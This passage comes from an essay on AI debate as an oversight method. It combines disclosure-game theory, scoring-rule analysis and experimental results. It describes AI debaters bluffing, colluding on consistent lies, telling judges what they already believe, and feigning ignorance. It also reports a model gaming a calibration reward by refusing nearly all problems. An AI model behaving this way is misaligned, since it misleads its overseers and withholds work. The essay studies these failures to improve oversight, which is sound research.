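| Sceptical receiver, shared ignorance | 0.042 | 0.057 |
| Naive receiver, independent ignorance | 0.042 | 0.052 |
| Naive receiver, shared ignorance | 0.042 | 0.063 |

For a sceptical receiver, a correlation of about 0.2 is enough to make the opposed panel better than a panel with two experts on the same side. Correlation removes the benefit of the second same-side expert, while the opposed panel's error stays the same.

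A naive receiver should prefer opposed experts whether the experts' ignorance is independent or shared, and in this example that holds however likely they are to be informed. Experts on the same side do well only if the receiver can draw the right conclusion from their silence. The theory therefore weakens the general case for using opposed experts, but that case remains fairly strong when the judge is the kind that AI debate is meant to help.

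Bhattacharya and Mukherjee (2013), in *Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence*, found that making an expert more likely to observe the state does not necessarily help the receiver either. The uneven pair above suggests why. When the association became better informed, the council had more reason to suspect it of hiding something, which made it easier for the contractor to hide its own results.

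These models treat the probability that a sender is informed as fixed, but senders often have to look for evidence. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* lets experts decide how much costly information to acquire before choosing what to reveal. Each expert acquires less when others acquire more, and the receiver may prefer to consult a single biased expert even when another with the opposite bias is available. Bhattacharya and colleagues also describe earlier work that reached the opposite conclusion, in which opposed experts have stronger incentives to search.

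### The burden of proof

When a receiver hears nothing, which way she should lean depends on who was more likely to have evidence. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) studies an arbitrator who sets the compensation that a defendant owes a plaintiff. Both parties can submit verifiable evidence, but the arbitrator cannot verify how much they know, so the unravelling argument does not apply. Shin finds equilibria in which the arbitrator follows a simple rule, and shows how the rule should change as the parties become better or worse informed.

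In an example much simpler than Shin's model, the bridge is equally likely to be sound or unsafe. If it is unsafe, the contractor can prove this with probability 0.9. If it is sound, the association can prove that with probability 0.5. When neither offers proof, the bridge is five times as likely to be sound as unsafe, since this happens with 50% of sound bridges and 10% of unsafe ones. The council should therefore treat the bridge as sound unless the contractor proves otherwise. This rule puts the burden of proof on the better-informed party, and the council decides correctly 95% of the time. A naive council that tosses a coin when neither side offers proof is right only 85% of the time.

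In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, Shin (1998) compared an adversarial procedure, in which the opposing parties make their cases to an arbitrator, with an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates and decides based on what she finds. Shin concluded that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because she can assign the burden of proof effectively.

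The same is true in the bridge example. The contractor and the association have, on average, a 0.7 chance of being able to prove their case. A council that investigated for itself, with a 0.7 chance of finding the answer and a coin toss otherwise, would be right 85% of the time. That is worse than the 95% it achieves by hearing both sides and placing the burden of proof well, but no worse than a naive council that hears both sides. The whole advantage of the adversarial procedure here comes from knowing how to interpret a side's silence.

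In a 1996 version of the paper, Shin attributed the advantage to increasing returns: each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the last, which is not true of the arbitrator's own information. In the example, raising the contractor's chance of having proof from 0.3 to 0.5 would not improve the council's accuracy, because the association would still be at least as well informed and would carry the burden of proof. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 would increase the council's accuracy from 75% to 95%.

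This is only partly encouraging for AI debate, because a judge has to know which debater was more likely to have evidence on the question to place the burden of proof. A judge who knows little about the subject may have no idea. If the debaters are two copies of one model, neither may be better informed. When the senders in the bridge example are equally informed, no way of assigning the burden does better than a coin toss.

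### Claims without evidence

So far every sender has been able to prove whatever it chose to disclose. Most of what AI debaters say is closer to cheap talk, where the quality of the senders' knowledge also matters. *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) found that several senders can fully reveal the state through cheap talk when it has several dimensions, such as a bridge's strength and repair cost, but not when it is a single number. The senders in that model know the state perfectly.

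Battaglini (2004), in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts*, shows that full revelation is impossible when biased experts have noisy private information. If two experts know the state exactly, any disagreement proves that one is lying. If their information is noisy, honest experts will sometimes disagree too, so the receiver can't tell dishonesty from error. Battaglini describes a trade-off between how truthful each expert is and how many experts' signals the receiver can combine to reduce the noise.

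The damage can be small. In one equilibrium, the outcome approaches what it would be with no hidden information as the experts' signals become more precise. The inefficiency also shrinks towards zero as the number of experts grows, even if each remains imperfectly informed. But combining signals reduces noise only if the experts make different errors. Ten copies of a model that all misjudge the steel in the same way would give the council no more information than one copy.

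## When both debaters lack the same fact

If nobody has tested a bridge's steel in the cold, two debaters cannot tell a council whether the steel turns brittle, no matter how the council rewards them. They may still know many other things about the bridge. Under the right conditions, competition between opposing debaters brings out everything they know, and the council can then make the best decision possible with that information.

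### The best decision the senders' information allows

The disclosure theorem still holds when both senders lack the same fact if we redefine the state as everything the senders jointly know about the bridge's condition, rather than the condition itself. Two senders with the same information know this new state by definition, so the proof works as before. The receiver then makes the best decision given what the senders know, though it may still be wrong given the truth.

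The bridge is again sound, worn or unsafe with equal probability, and the contractor, taxpayers' association and payoffs are the same as before. This time the survey covers the deck and piers but not the foundations, so it cannot establish the bridge's condition. Both senders have a copy. The survey's findings are good, mixed or poor, also with equal probability.

| Finding | Sound | Worn | Unsafe | Best decision | Council's average payoff |
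|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 80% | 15% | 5% | Leave it | −0.60 |
| Mixed | 15% | 70% | 15% | Repair it | −0.45 |
| Poor | 5% | 15% | 80% | Replace it | −0.35 |

The association shows a good finding and the contractor shows a poor one, for the same reasons as when the survey was complete. The council's payoff averages about −0.47. It would average −1 with no survey and 0 if the senders knew the bridge's true condition, so disclosure recovers a little over half the value of full information. After a good finding the council leaves the bridge alone, and one time in twenty the bridge is unsafe. Neither sender has misled the council when this happens, and no disclosure rule would have prevented the mistake.

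Competition adds no knowledge here, because two debaters with identical information know no more together than each knows alone. It can only stop one of them from hiding or distorting what they both know.

The receiver also has to know more under the restated theorem. When a sender could prove that the bridge was unsafe, the council only had to look up the right decision. Now it has to know how strongly a good survey of the deck and piers indicates that the foundations are sound. Suppose that, after a good survey, there was still a one-in-four chance that the bridge was unsafe and a three-in-four chance that it was sound. Repair would then be better than doing nothing (−1.25 against −1.5), but a council that took the survey as proof of soundness would do nothing. The contractor would gladly produce any records of well-surveyed bridges that later failed, but if none existed, the council would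 have to judge for itself how much the survey showed.

If there is no report on the foundations, a sceptical receiver may still suspect that somebody is hiding one, whereas a naive receiver would not, and is better off in that respect.

### How the premises fare with AI debaters

The guarantee now holds only if the debaters have the same information, can prove what they know, and have opposed interests given that information.

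Two copies of one model reading the same documents have nearly the same information. Irving and colleagues suggest going further by letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal numbers its network computed on earlier turns. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

Formal models of AI debate mostly do not cover debaters who lack the same fact. In the model from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), both debaters see the true state of the world before they choose their answers. The paper describes debaters with imperfect information as a possible extension, particularly relevant to questions about human preferences, such as which restaurant someone should visit. Both debaters could easily be ignorant of that person's tastes.

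The provability premise fails first. In the economic models, a sender without a report can send only an empty message, but a debater without one can still write "This steel cracks at minus ten degrees". That sentence looks the same as it would from a debater that had run the test.

Irving and colleagues remark that debating a coin flip is useless if nobody reveals the coin. The debaters may have seen the coin but be unable to show it, or they may never have seen it. Either way, the judge hears one debater say heads and the other say tails. But if nobody has seen the coin, a good answer is that heads and tails are equally likely. A judge who started with that belief would keep it if the debaters could send only hard evidence, because they would have none to send. If they can also argue without evidence, one of them may talk her out of it, leaving her worse off than if she had heard nothing.

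The threat of checking can partly substitute for hard evidence in a debate. Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The players can say whatever they like to the judge, and each may reveal one pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel and Bob knows it, he can reveal that pixel and win. If he doesn't, the judge can take that as an admission that Alice told the truth. In informal play, the researchers found it extremely difficult to lie when the players knew how to play.

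Both players had seen the photograph, however. Suppose that one corner is missing and Alice describes what was there. Bob does not know whether she is right and has no pixel to reveal that could contradict her. If he does not challenge her, he is not conceding that she is right, and a judge who assumes he is will believe a guess. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of their main model, reasoning that a debater does not gain by lying if the opponent can point out the lie and the judge can then test and penalise it. When both debaters lack the fact, the opponent cannot point out the lie, and there may be nothing for the judge to test.

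The debaters' interests are still opposed in that only one can win, but the theorem requires them to disagree about the decision. Because AI debaters choose which answers to defend, both may choose the one the judge already favours, and then neither has a reason to correct her. An informed debater would have a reason to defend a different answer because it could show that the shared one was wrong, whereas without that knowledge it would just be arguing for an answer the judge favours less.

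### When the facts limit what each side can argue

Studying debates without unverifiable talk shows how much of the problem such talk causes. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies debates in which the true situation limits the arguments each side can make. A judge announces in advance how she will pick the winner. Each debater then makes one of the arguments available to it or does nothing. The debaters care only about winning, and each knows whether it should win.

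In their main example, a politician consults two economists to learn whether minimum wage rises have gone with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past rises, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can find four, so she can't tell which side has more support just by asking for them. But she could announce that she will be more impressed by examples from countries with seven letters in their names. This rule is unrelated to economics, but it helps whichever economist has more examples to choose from. Heckett and Conitzer show that if each economist knows the other's examples, rules that exploit this advantage can identify the better-supported side at least 99.99% of the time.

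If the economists do not know each other's examples, the politician can rank all possible submissions at random and choose the economist who submits the higher-ranked one. On average over such rankings, the wrong side wins with probability

*l* / (*w* + *l*),

where *w* and *l* are the numbers of submissions available to the side that should win and the side that should lose. There are 35,960 ways to choose four examples from 32 and 70 ways to choose four from 8, so the error is about 0.2%.

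The method depends on the right side having many more arguments. If both sides have the same number, the ranking rule does no better than a coin toss. If neither side has any, no rule does better than a coin toss. Two debaters asked about untested steel have no arguments if we allow them only verifiable ones.

The example also illustrates the restated guarantee. Heckett and Conitzer define the economist who ought to win as the one with more historical examples, so a politician can use a good rule to find out which side the record supports. If the record leaves out something that both economists have missed, the rule will still pick the side with more examples, even if that side's policy would do harm.

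### Can "I don't know" win?

When the debaters' information leaves a question open, the best answer may be that nobody knows. A debater will give that answer only if it can win with it. Irving and colleagues would require a debater to argue that it does not know the answer, and they give examples of how the argument might go.

In one debate about where to go on holiday, Alice says that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare with confidence. To defeat her, Bob has to name an advantage of Bali that the judge does not think is offset by some incomparable advantage of Alaska.

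Another example involves a board game that may go on for a very long time, in a debate limited to 100 moves. Alice claims that the game will take too long to settle. Bob then plays to win quickly while Alice plays to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If he does not, Alice has shown that the answer depends on moves beyond the debate's limit.

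Alice needs to do more than point out that long games exist. Irving and colleagues show this with two small game trees, in which each path of moves ends in a number. One player wants a high number and the other a low one, and the question is whether best play leads to 4 or less. Some paths are three moves long, but the debaters can play only two moves.

- In the first tree, the low player can always reach a 4 or a 2 within two moves. The longer paths make no difference, so a plea of ignorance fails.
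- In the second tree, best play leads to 5, but only at the end of a three-move path. The high player heads for that path. The low player can avoid it only by accepting a 10, which is worse for him. The high player cannot show the 5 in two moves but can show that two moves do not settle the question.

In all the game examples, the debate is too short, but no fact is missing. Debaters with enough computing power would know the whole game tree. Alice can prove that the question is open because the rules list every possible move and the judge can check the moves she sees.

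Nothing comparable exists for the steel. A debater can show the judge a survey that contains no cold-weather test, but it cannot prove that no such test exists. It can, however, ask its opponent to produce one. If the opponent has claimed that the steel cracks at exactly minus ten degrees, a judge may reasonably expect a measurement and count its absence against the claim. This works less well for vague claims, such as "Steel of that age tends to be brittle", because the judge may not know what evidence to ask for.

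A debater can also defeat a good answer by pleading ignorance. Irving and colleagues discuss a debate about a random process, such as how a simulated economy will develop. A dishonest debater could choose the random events so that each step looked plausible but the final result was extremely unlikely. Its opponent could respond with another plausible run that ended quite differently, as evidence that a single run does not settle the question. But the same response works against an honest debater who has presented a typical run. Irving and colleagues leave open how to tell the two cases apart.

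### How often an admission should win

A simple calculation shows why the judge has to get the balance right. Let *w* be the probability that a debater who admits ignorance beats one who asserts an answer. If both debaters do the same thing, each wins half the time.

Against an opponent who asserts an answer, a debater does better to assert one too if *w* is below one half, and to admit ignorance if *w* is above one half. So if *w* is the same for every question, the debaters will either bluff when they know nothing or claim ignorance when they know the answer, depending on the value of *w*.

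An honest result requires *w* to be above one half when neither debater can support an answer and below one half when the opponent can. The second condition is easier to meet because an opponent with good evidence can show it to the judge. To meet the first, the judge must notice that a fluent, confident assertion is unsupported, and the only help comes from a debater who does not know whether the assertion is true.

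If the judge has to err, there is a case for erring towards admissions of ignorance. Discussing debates that are too hard for the judge to follow, Irving and colleagues write, "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." Too many admissions are also easier to notice than too few.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol that builds this preference into its rules. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability. The prover then picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

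If the prover argues that the bridge will survive the winter because its steel stays tough at minus twenty, the estimator can give the claim about the steel a probability of 50%. The prover has no test to show that 50% is too low, so its argument should fail. The prover has to show that the estimator's doubt is unreasonable, so the estimator does not have to prove that nobody knows whether the steel stays tough.

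The protocol also rejects some true claims. An honest prover is guaranteed to succeed only if it can break its claim down into smaller problems it can solve, in such a way that slightly different probabilities would not overturn the conclusion. When no such breakdown is possible, the protocol rejects the argument, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as erring on the side of safety. Whether rejection is safer for the town depends on which claim the prover had to defend. The town might close a sound bridge if the protocol rejects "The bridge is safe", or leave a dangerous one open if it rejects "The bridge is unsafe". The protocol also relies on human judgement to settle the smallest claims, so a judge's unfounded hunch about the steel could still affect the result.

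### What an uncertain debater gains by bluffing

Suppose both debaters think there is a 50% chance that the steel turns brittle at minus twenty. The judge has no evidence either, but she once read about a bridge that collapsed in winter. If one debater argues that the steel is brittle and the other that it is not, she rules for "brittle" 60% of the time.

When the whole reward goes to the winner, a debater who argues for "brittle" against an opponent who argues the other side wins 60% of such debates. Both debaters therefore prefer to argue for "brittle". When both do, each wins half the time, and switching sides would lower that to 40%. The judge hears two advocates agree on a claim that neither thinks more likely than not. If she treats their agreement as evidence, she will be more confident in the claim than before the debate, although she has learned nothing about the steel.

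Winner-take-all payoffs also encourage gambling. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where the size of a defeat does not matter, so a player who is behind may start a large fight that worsens the expected final score but raises the chance of winning. A losing debater might likewise look for a subtle argument that might prove important, which could be useful, or try a misleading one.

One suggested remedy is for the judge to give one debater a score between −1 and 1 and the other the negative of that score. Suppose a debater is sure to score −0.2 unless it makes a wild claim, which has a 30% chance of raising its score to 0.2 and a 70% chance of lowering it to −0.8. The claim is worth making if only winning counts, because it raises the chance of winning from zero to 30%, but not under graded scores, because it lowers the expected score from −0.2 to −0.5.

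Graded scores discourage debaters from gambling, but not from telling the judge what the judge already suspects, because the judge still gives the score. Irving and colleagues also suggest that when an argument combines several weak pieces of evidence, debaters could state their confidence in each one. An opponent could then attack a weak piece of evidence only if the debater had overstated their confidence in it. But when nobody has tested the steel, the judge may not be able to tell whether a stated confidence of 90% is too high.

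### Scoring a stated probability

A more direct approach is to have each debater state a probability and score it once the truth is known. Let the outcome be 1 if the steel turns out to be brittle and 0 if it does not, and let the debater's score be

1 − (report − outcome)².

A debater that believes the chance is 50% can expect a score of 0.75 if it reports 0.5. If it reports 0.9, it scores 0.99 when the steel is brittle and 0.19 when it is not, for an average of 0.59. Statisticians call a rule like this a proper scoring rule because a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes.

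This works only because nature determines the outcome. If we replace the outcome with the judge's verdict, the same formula rewards a different report. The following table shows the expected score when the verdict favours "brittle" 60% of the time, and when the judge always rules for the answer she finds more likely.

| Reported chance that the steel is brittle | Scored against the outcome | Scored against a verdict that favours "brittle" 60% of the time | Scored against a verdict that always favours "brittle" |
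|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | **0.75** | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.74 | **0.76** | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | **1.00** |

In the third column, the best report is 0.6, which predicts the judge's decision and gives no information about the steel. In the last column, the judge leans slightly but consistently to one side, so the best report is complete certainty, even though the debater doesn't know the truth about the steel.

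Kovařík and Carey's main model uses a rule of this second kind. If the debaters answer *a*₁ and *a*₂ and the judge's final belief is *b*, the first debater receives

|*b* − *a*₂| − |*b* − *a*₁|,

and the second receives the negative of this. Each debater therefore wants its answer to be closer to the judge's final belief than its opponent's is. If nothing they can show will move the judge from 0.6, a debater that answers 0.6 gains 0.1 from an opponent that honestly answers 0.5.

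Kovařík and Carey's model assumes that the judge starts with accurate probabilities and updates them correctly on each piece of evidence. With such a judge and no further evidence, an answer that matches her belief is the best available, as the restated guarantee requires. This can fail when her starting belief is wrong, a case they list for future work.

The rule can also reward debaters for pretending not to know the answer. In one of their examples, adapted here, the question is whether an odd number of four switches are on. The judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be on or off, so she stays at 50% until she has seen all four. Each debater can reveal only three, so either one can prevent her from seeing all four by revealing only irrelevant facts. Both debaters therefore do best by answering 50%, although both know the true answer.

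Kovařík and Carey suggest that a debate is probably not tracking the truth if reversing the speaking order greatly changes the debaters' payoffs. This test would detect a judge who sides with whoever spoke last, but it would miss one who stays at 60% whatever the order, because both debaters have already adjusted their answers to suit her.

### Where the outcome comes from

We can score debaters against outcomes and still keep them opposed. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for apparent honesty, because they could then collude on consistent lies. Kovařík and Carey describe the resulting bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". We can avoid this by rewarding each debater with its own score minus its opponent's. If one debater reports 0.5 and the other reports 0.9, the first has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.59 = 0.16, and the second has −0.16. Neither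 can change the other's score by changing its own report, so each still does best by reporting honestly.

Finding an outcome to score against is harder. If the town can test the steel, it can score the debaters on the result, but then it hardly needs their opinions. Debate is meant for questions that humans cannot check directly, and the outcomes of many of those may never be known. One compromise is to train debaters on questions whose answers will become known and hope that their honesty about uncertainty carries over to the rest. The scoring rule does not guarantee that it will. A debater that could recognise which questions had outcomes would have a reason to report honestly on those and tell the judge what she wanted to hear on the others.

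Research on fallible judges faces the same difficulty. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers a judge who is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which ones. Its protocol lets the debater who attacks a claim overrule the judge's answers on up to that fraction of questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the defender can win only with an argument that would still hold if the judge made that many errors. An argument that depended on the judge's hunch about winter collapses would presumably fail.

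A reader asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with the judge's. Someone suggested in reply that larger teams with more expertise and time could sometimes provide better answers. That would help if the judge lacked only time or expertise, but a larger team without a test of the steel would also have to guess.

### Attempts to train calibrated debaters

A proper scoring rule gives the best score to a debater that reports its belief, but that belief may be poor. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives some reason to expect overconfidence. Several recent projects try to make models state better-calibrated confidence, so that answers given with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. Most of this work concerns multi-agent debate, in which models compare answers and revise them. Unlike the debaters in the game that Irving and colleagues proposed,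 these models are usually trying to reach a correct answer together, but the same problem arises of how to reward an admission of doubt.

One approach separates the statement of confidence from the argument. In *Refine and Align* (2025), a model first answers a question about an image. It then rates how ambiguous and complex the question is and how able the model is to answer it, and gives an overall confidence between 0 and 1. After that, it argues for a stance the system assigns. A judge who saw the confidence ratings could learn that a debater had doubts, even if its argument showed none. However, if winning depended on the judge's reaction to those ratings, a debater would have a reason to exaggerate them as well.

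Another approach corrects a model's confidence scores after the model produces them. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) had pairs of models debate exam questions while seeing each other's confidence. In one pairing, the final answers were right 83.5% of the time with corrected confidence and 80.1% with raw confidence. Raw scores often failed to show which model knew more about the question. The correction used in that pairing, Platt scaling, is normally fitted to questions with known answers, so it too needs a source of known outcomes. It also helps most when one model knows something the other does not. If both lack the same fact, good calibration can reveal that they lack it but cannot supply it.

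Training on confidence can have side effects. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) rewarded models for correct answers and well-judged confidence. During training, the models stopped engaging with each other's reasoning or confidence and gave only a final answer. This would be expected if the reward depended only on the answer and the stated confidence, because arguing would not itself be rewarded. The researchers added a rule to encourage the models to respond to one another.

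Training can make a model plead ignorance too often, and the clearest example comes from outside debate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems under several reward schemes. The model declined to answer about 3% of the problems before training, 98.8% after training with the Brier score (the squared error used in the formula above), and 99.9% after training with the logarithmic score, another standard proper rule.

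A likely explanation is that the model could choose what it was confident about. In the steel example, the question is fixed and the debater can vary only its report. A model scored on its confidence in its own answer can instead decline to answer, report zero confidence that it is right, and get a perfect score of 1. If it works out an answer with a 90% chance of being right and honestly reports 0.9, its expected score is only 0.91. The refusals had little to do with difficulty, since under the Brier score the model declined 97.5% of the easy problems and 98.6% of the hard ones.

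A third reward, Log-1, brought the rate down to 0.55%. Even on the hard problems, the model declined to answer only 0.67% of the time, compared with 4.1% before training. With Log-1, the model no longer refused almost everything, but such a low rate does not show that it had learned to admit ignorance when it should.

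## Experiments with debaters who may not know the answer

Experiments on debate between language models use two designs that have little in common except the name. One is judged debate, the game that Irving and colleagues proposed. The other is cooperative debate, in which models read one another's answers, revise their own and usually vote on the group's answer.

Judged debate could show whether uninformed debaters mislead a judge, but only if some debaters don't know the answer, and experimenters have often made sure that the debaters know it. In cooperative debate, the models often don't know the answer and get many of the questions wrong, but no model gains by exposing another's mistake. These experiments can therefore show how a shared error spreads, but not whether competition would have stopped it.

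The value of a result also depends on how researchers determine what the debaters know. They can control it, for instance by giving the debaters a text or dictating a wrong answer. They can also measure it by testing the models alone, or simply assume that a strong model is well informed.

### Debaters who have read the text

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of around 7,000 tokens (roughly 5,000 words). Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. Each debater had to defend one of two answers over three rounds. For comparison, the study also tested consultancy, in which the judge questions a single model arguing for an answer that is wrong half the time.

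| Right answers | AI judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

This setup is close to a disclosure game because the debaters had hard evidence. A tool marked every quotation that matched the story, and the judge was told to trust only marked quotations. Khan and colleagues also kept only questions that every unhurried human reader had answered correctly and called unambiguous, so the answer was in the text, which both debaters could read and quote. The theory of informed senders predicts a gain under these conditions, but such a gain is weak evidence about debaters who have to guess.

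Debaters who have the text may still misunderstand it. An AI judge that could read the story answered 92.5% of the questions correctly, so debaters of similar ability may have had the wrong answer to about one question in thirteen.

As the debaters became more persuasive, judges became more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more than the side with the wrong one. In consultancy, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The results probably differ because a skilled debater finds better quotations, and the story contains more of them for the right answer. If neither debater had the story, persuasiveness might help both sides equally.

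It is also unclear how much debaters gain from answering each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared debate with a format in which two models argue for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments. Judges were right 77% of the time in debate and almost as often in the other format. Either the debaters did not meaningfully refute each other, or the judges did not benefit from reading the refutations. This hardly matters when the debaters are informed, since the side with the evidence only has to show it. It matters more when both sides may be guessing, because a judge who gains nothing from rebuttals is unlikely to learn from them that a claim was a guess.

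### Debaters with only their training to go on

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave the debaters no hidden text. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, and assigned one statement to each debater.

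Five experiments involved 507 people in total. Each person chose between two statements, then chose again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant. By design, about half started with a false belief about the general topic. For instance, someone who believes that supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research.

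In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Under consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, with no clear change. The debate percentages match 38 right answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 afterwards, so this central result is based on far fewer people than the total of 507.

The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and below chance. Judges who lost faith in their first answers and then guessed would move the group towards 50%, so the rise from 41% to 50% is weak evidence that debate led people to the truth. The rest of the rise is better evidence, but 92 people guessing at random would get at least 53 right about 9% of the time. A second experiment, in which people started close to chance, also suggests that debate helps. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read a debate, although the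 gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debate in a group afterwards did not improve accuracy further.

Results with AI judges were mixed. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance, and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than a coin toss. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and that most of the relevant facts were probably already in the AI judges' training data.

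The researchers assumed that Opus 4.5 was better informed than its judges because it ranks above them on general benchmarks. Since several of those judges already chose the true statement at least 84% of the time, Opus probably knew most of the answers too. Removing the hidden text therefore reduced the judge's disadvantage more than the debaters' knowledge.

### Measuring whether the critic knows more than the judge

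Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measured what the debaters knew. One copy of a model, the proposer, solves a problem and argues for its solution. Another copy, the critic, gives a verdict on whether the solution is correct, and may agree with the proposer. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct, based on the problem, the solution and the arguments. The comparison condition has no critic.

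The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles, all of which a computer can mark, so the researchers could score the critic's opinion and the judge's verdict against the truth. The score averages how well a model identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that always answers "correct" does badly.

| Task, debater and judge | Share each solves alone | Gain in the judge's score from adding a critic | How often the judge checked the solution itself, without and with a critic |
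|---|---|---|---|
| Programming: Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| Programming: gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points | 82%, 31% |
| Programming: Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67%, 53% |
| Logic: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Logic: Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |

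The last column covers only correct verdicts. The first gain shrank to 7.3 points when the judge's instructions were simpler.

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, the ones where the critic was meaningfully better than the judge alone at recognising wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (the gpt-oss pairing) or only 0.7 points better. The gap in problem-solving ability between judge and debater does not explain the results. Qwen3-4B scores 13 points lower than its debater at solving programming tasks, a wider gap than in the first row, but gained nothing from debate.

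When debate worked, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's, so the critic's knowledge roughly limited the judge's accuracy. The critic mostly erred by endorsing wrong solutions and seldom invented objections to right ones. We would expect this if two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge.

The judge's behaviour also mattered. In the failed pairings, judges checked solutions less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise. Both failed pairings lacked an informed critic as well as a judge who checked properly, so the experiment does not show what would happen if only one of these were missing. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis supported by five pairings.

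Letting the two sides answer each other made no measurable difference. On the pairings where debate helped, judges who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole debate 94 to 99% of the time. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate during training, gives some reason to think that this depends on the judge. That study weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible replies to fewer than fifty words. A reply from the second debater then helped, and a further reply from the first helped again, although that further reply had not helped the ordinary judge. A judge who can work through the problem only needs to hear what to look at, but one who cannot has to rely on the debaters to test each other's claims. Debate is meant for the second kind of judge, which is also the kind that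 ignorant debaters could most easily mislead.

### Groups that share a mistake

In cooperative debate, an error that most of the models share can drown out the evidence in the question. Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, explain this with a model in which each language model first infers an underlying idea, θ, from what it reads, and then answers according to that idea. If *x* is the question, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ are the answers from the previous round and *z*′ is a possible new answer, then the probability of *z*′ is proportional to

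Σ_θ *P*(*z*′ | θ) *P*(*x* | θ) *P*(θ) × *P*(*z*₁ | θ) × … × *P*(*z*ₙ | θ).

The terms before the first multiplication sign describe what the model would do alone. Each earlier answer then multiplies the weight of the ideas that would have made that answer likely.

Suppose a model considers a question about steel in the cold and, on its own, favours the right idea over a wrong one by four to one, or 80%. Suppose also that each answer it sees is twice as likely under the idea that answer reflects as under the other. Two answers that reflect the wrong idea bring the odds down to even, and a third brings them to one to two, so the model's confidence in the right idea falls to 33%. It falls just as far if the three answers come from copies of one model that all made the same mistake, because the formula counts them as separate pieces of evidence.

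Estornell and Liu say that a model has a misconception if it rates a wrong idea as a better explanation than the true one for more than half of the questions that the true idea generates. They prove that a group's average accuracy after debate falls as more of its models share a misconception. They add that including more models is unlikely to help, since models with similar training data tend to have the same misconceptions.

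To test how strongly a majority influences a model, the researchers picked a target answer at random, made some of eleven models give it and made the rest give a different one. Another model then read all eleven answers. The more of them gave the target answer, the more likely that model was to repeat it. The test shows that models follow a majority whose answer has nothing to do with the truth, but not how often a real majority is wrong.

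Their accuracy figures fit the theory. Six copies of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, debated for ten rounds. On arithmetic, accuracy rose from 53% for a single copy to 88%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common human misconceptions, it rose only from 61% to 63%. The gains likely differ because copies of one model make different arithmetic mistakes but repeat the same falsehoods. However, this comparison does not separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having six answers instead of one.

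### What discussion adds to a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the two effects by comparing the group's answer after debate with a simple vote on its members' first answers. They tested groups of five debaters on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and human preferences.

| Average accuracy over seven benchmarks | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
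|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |

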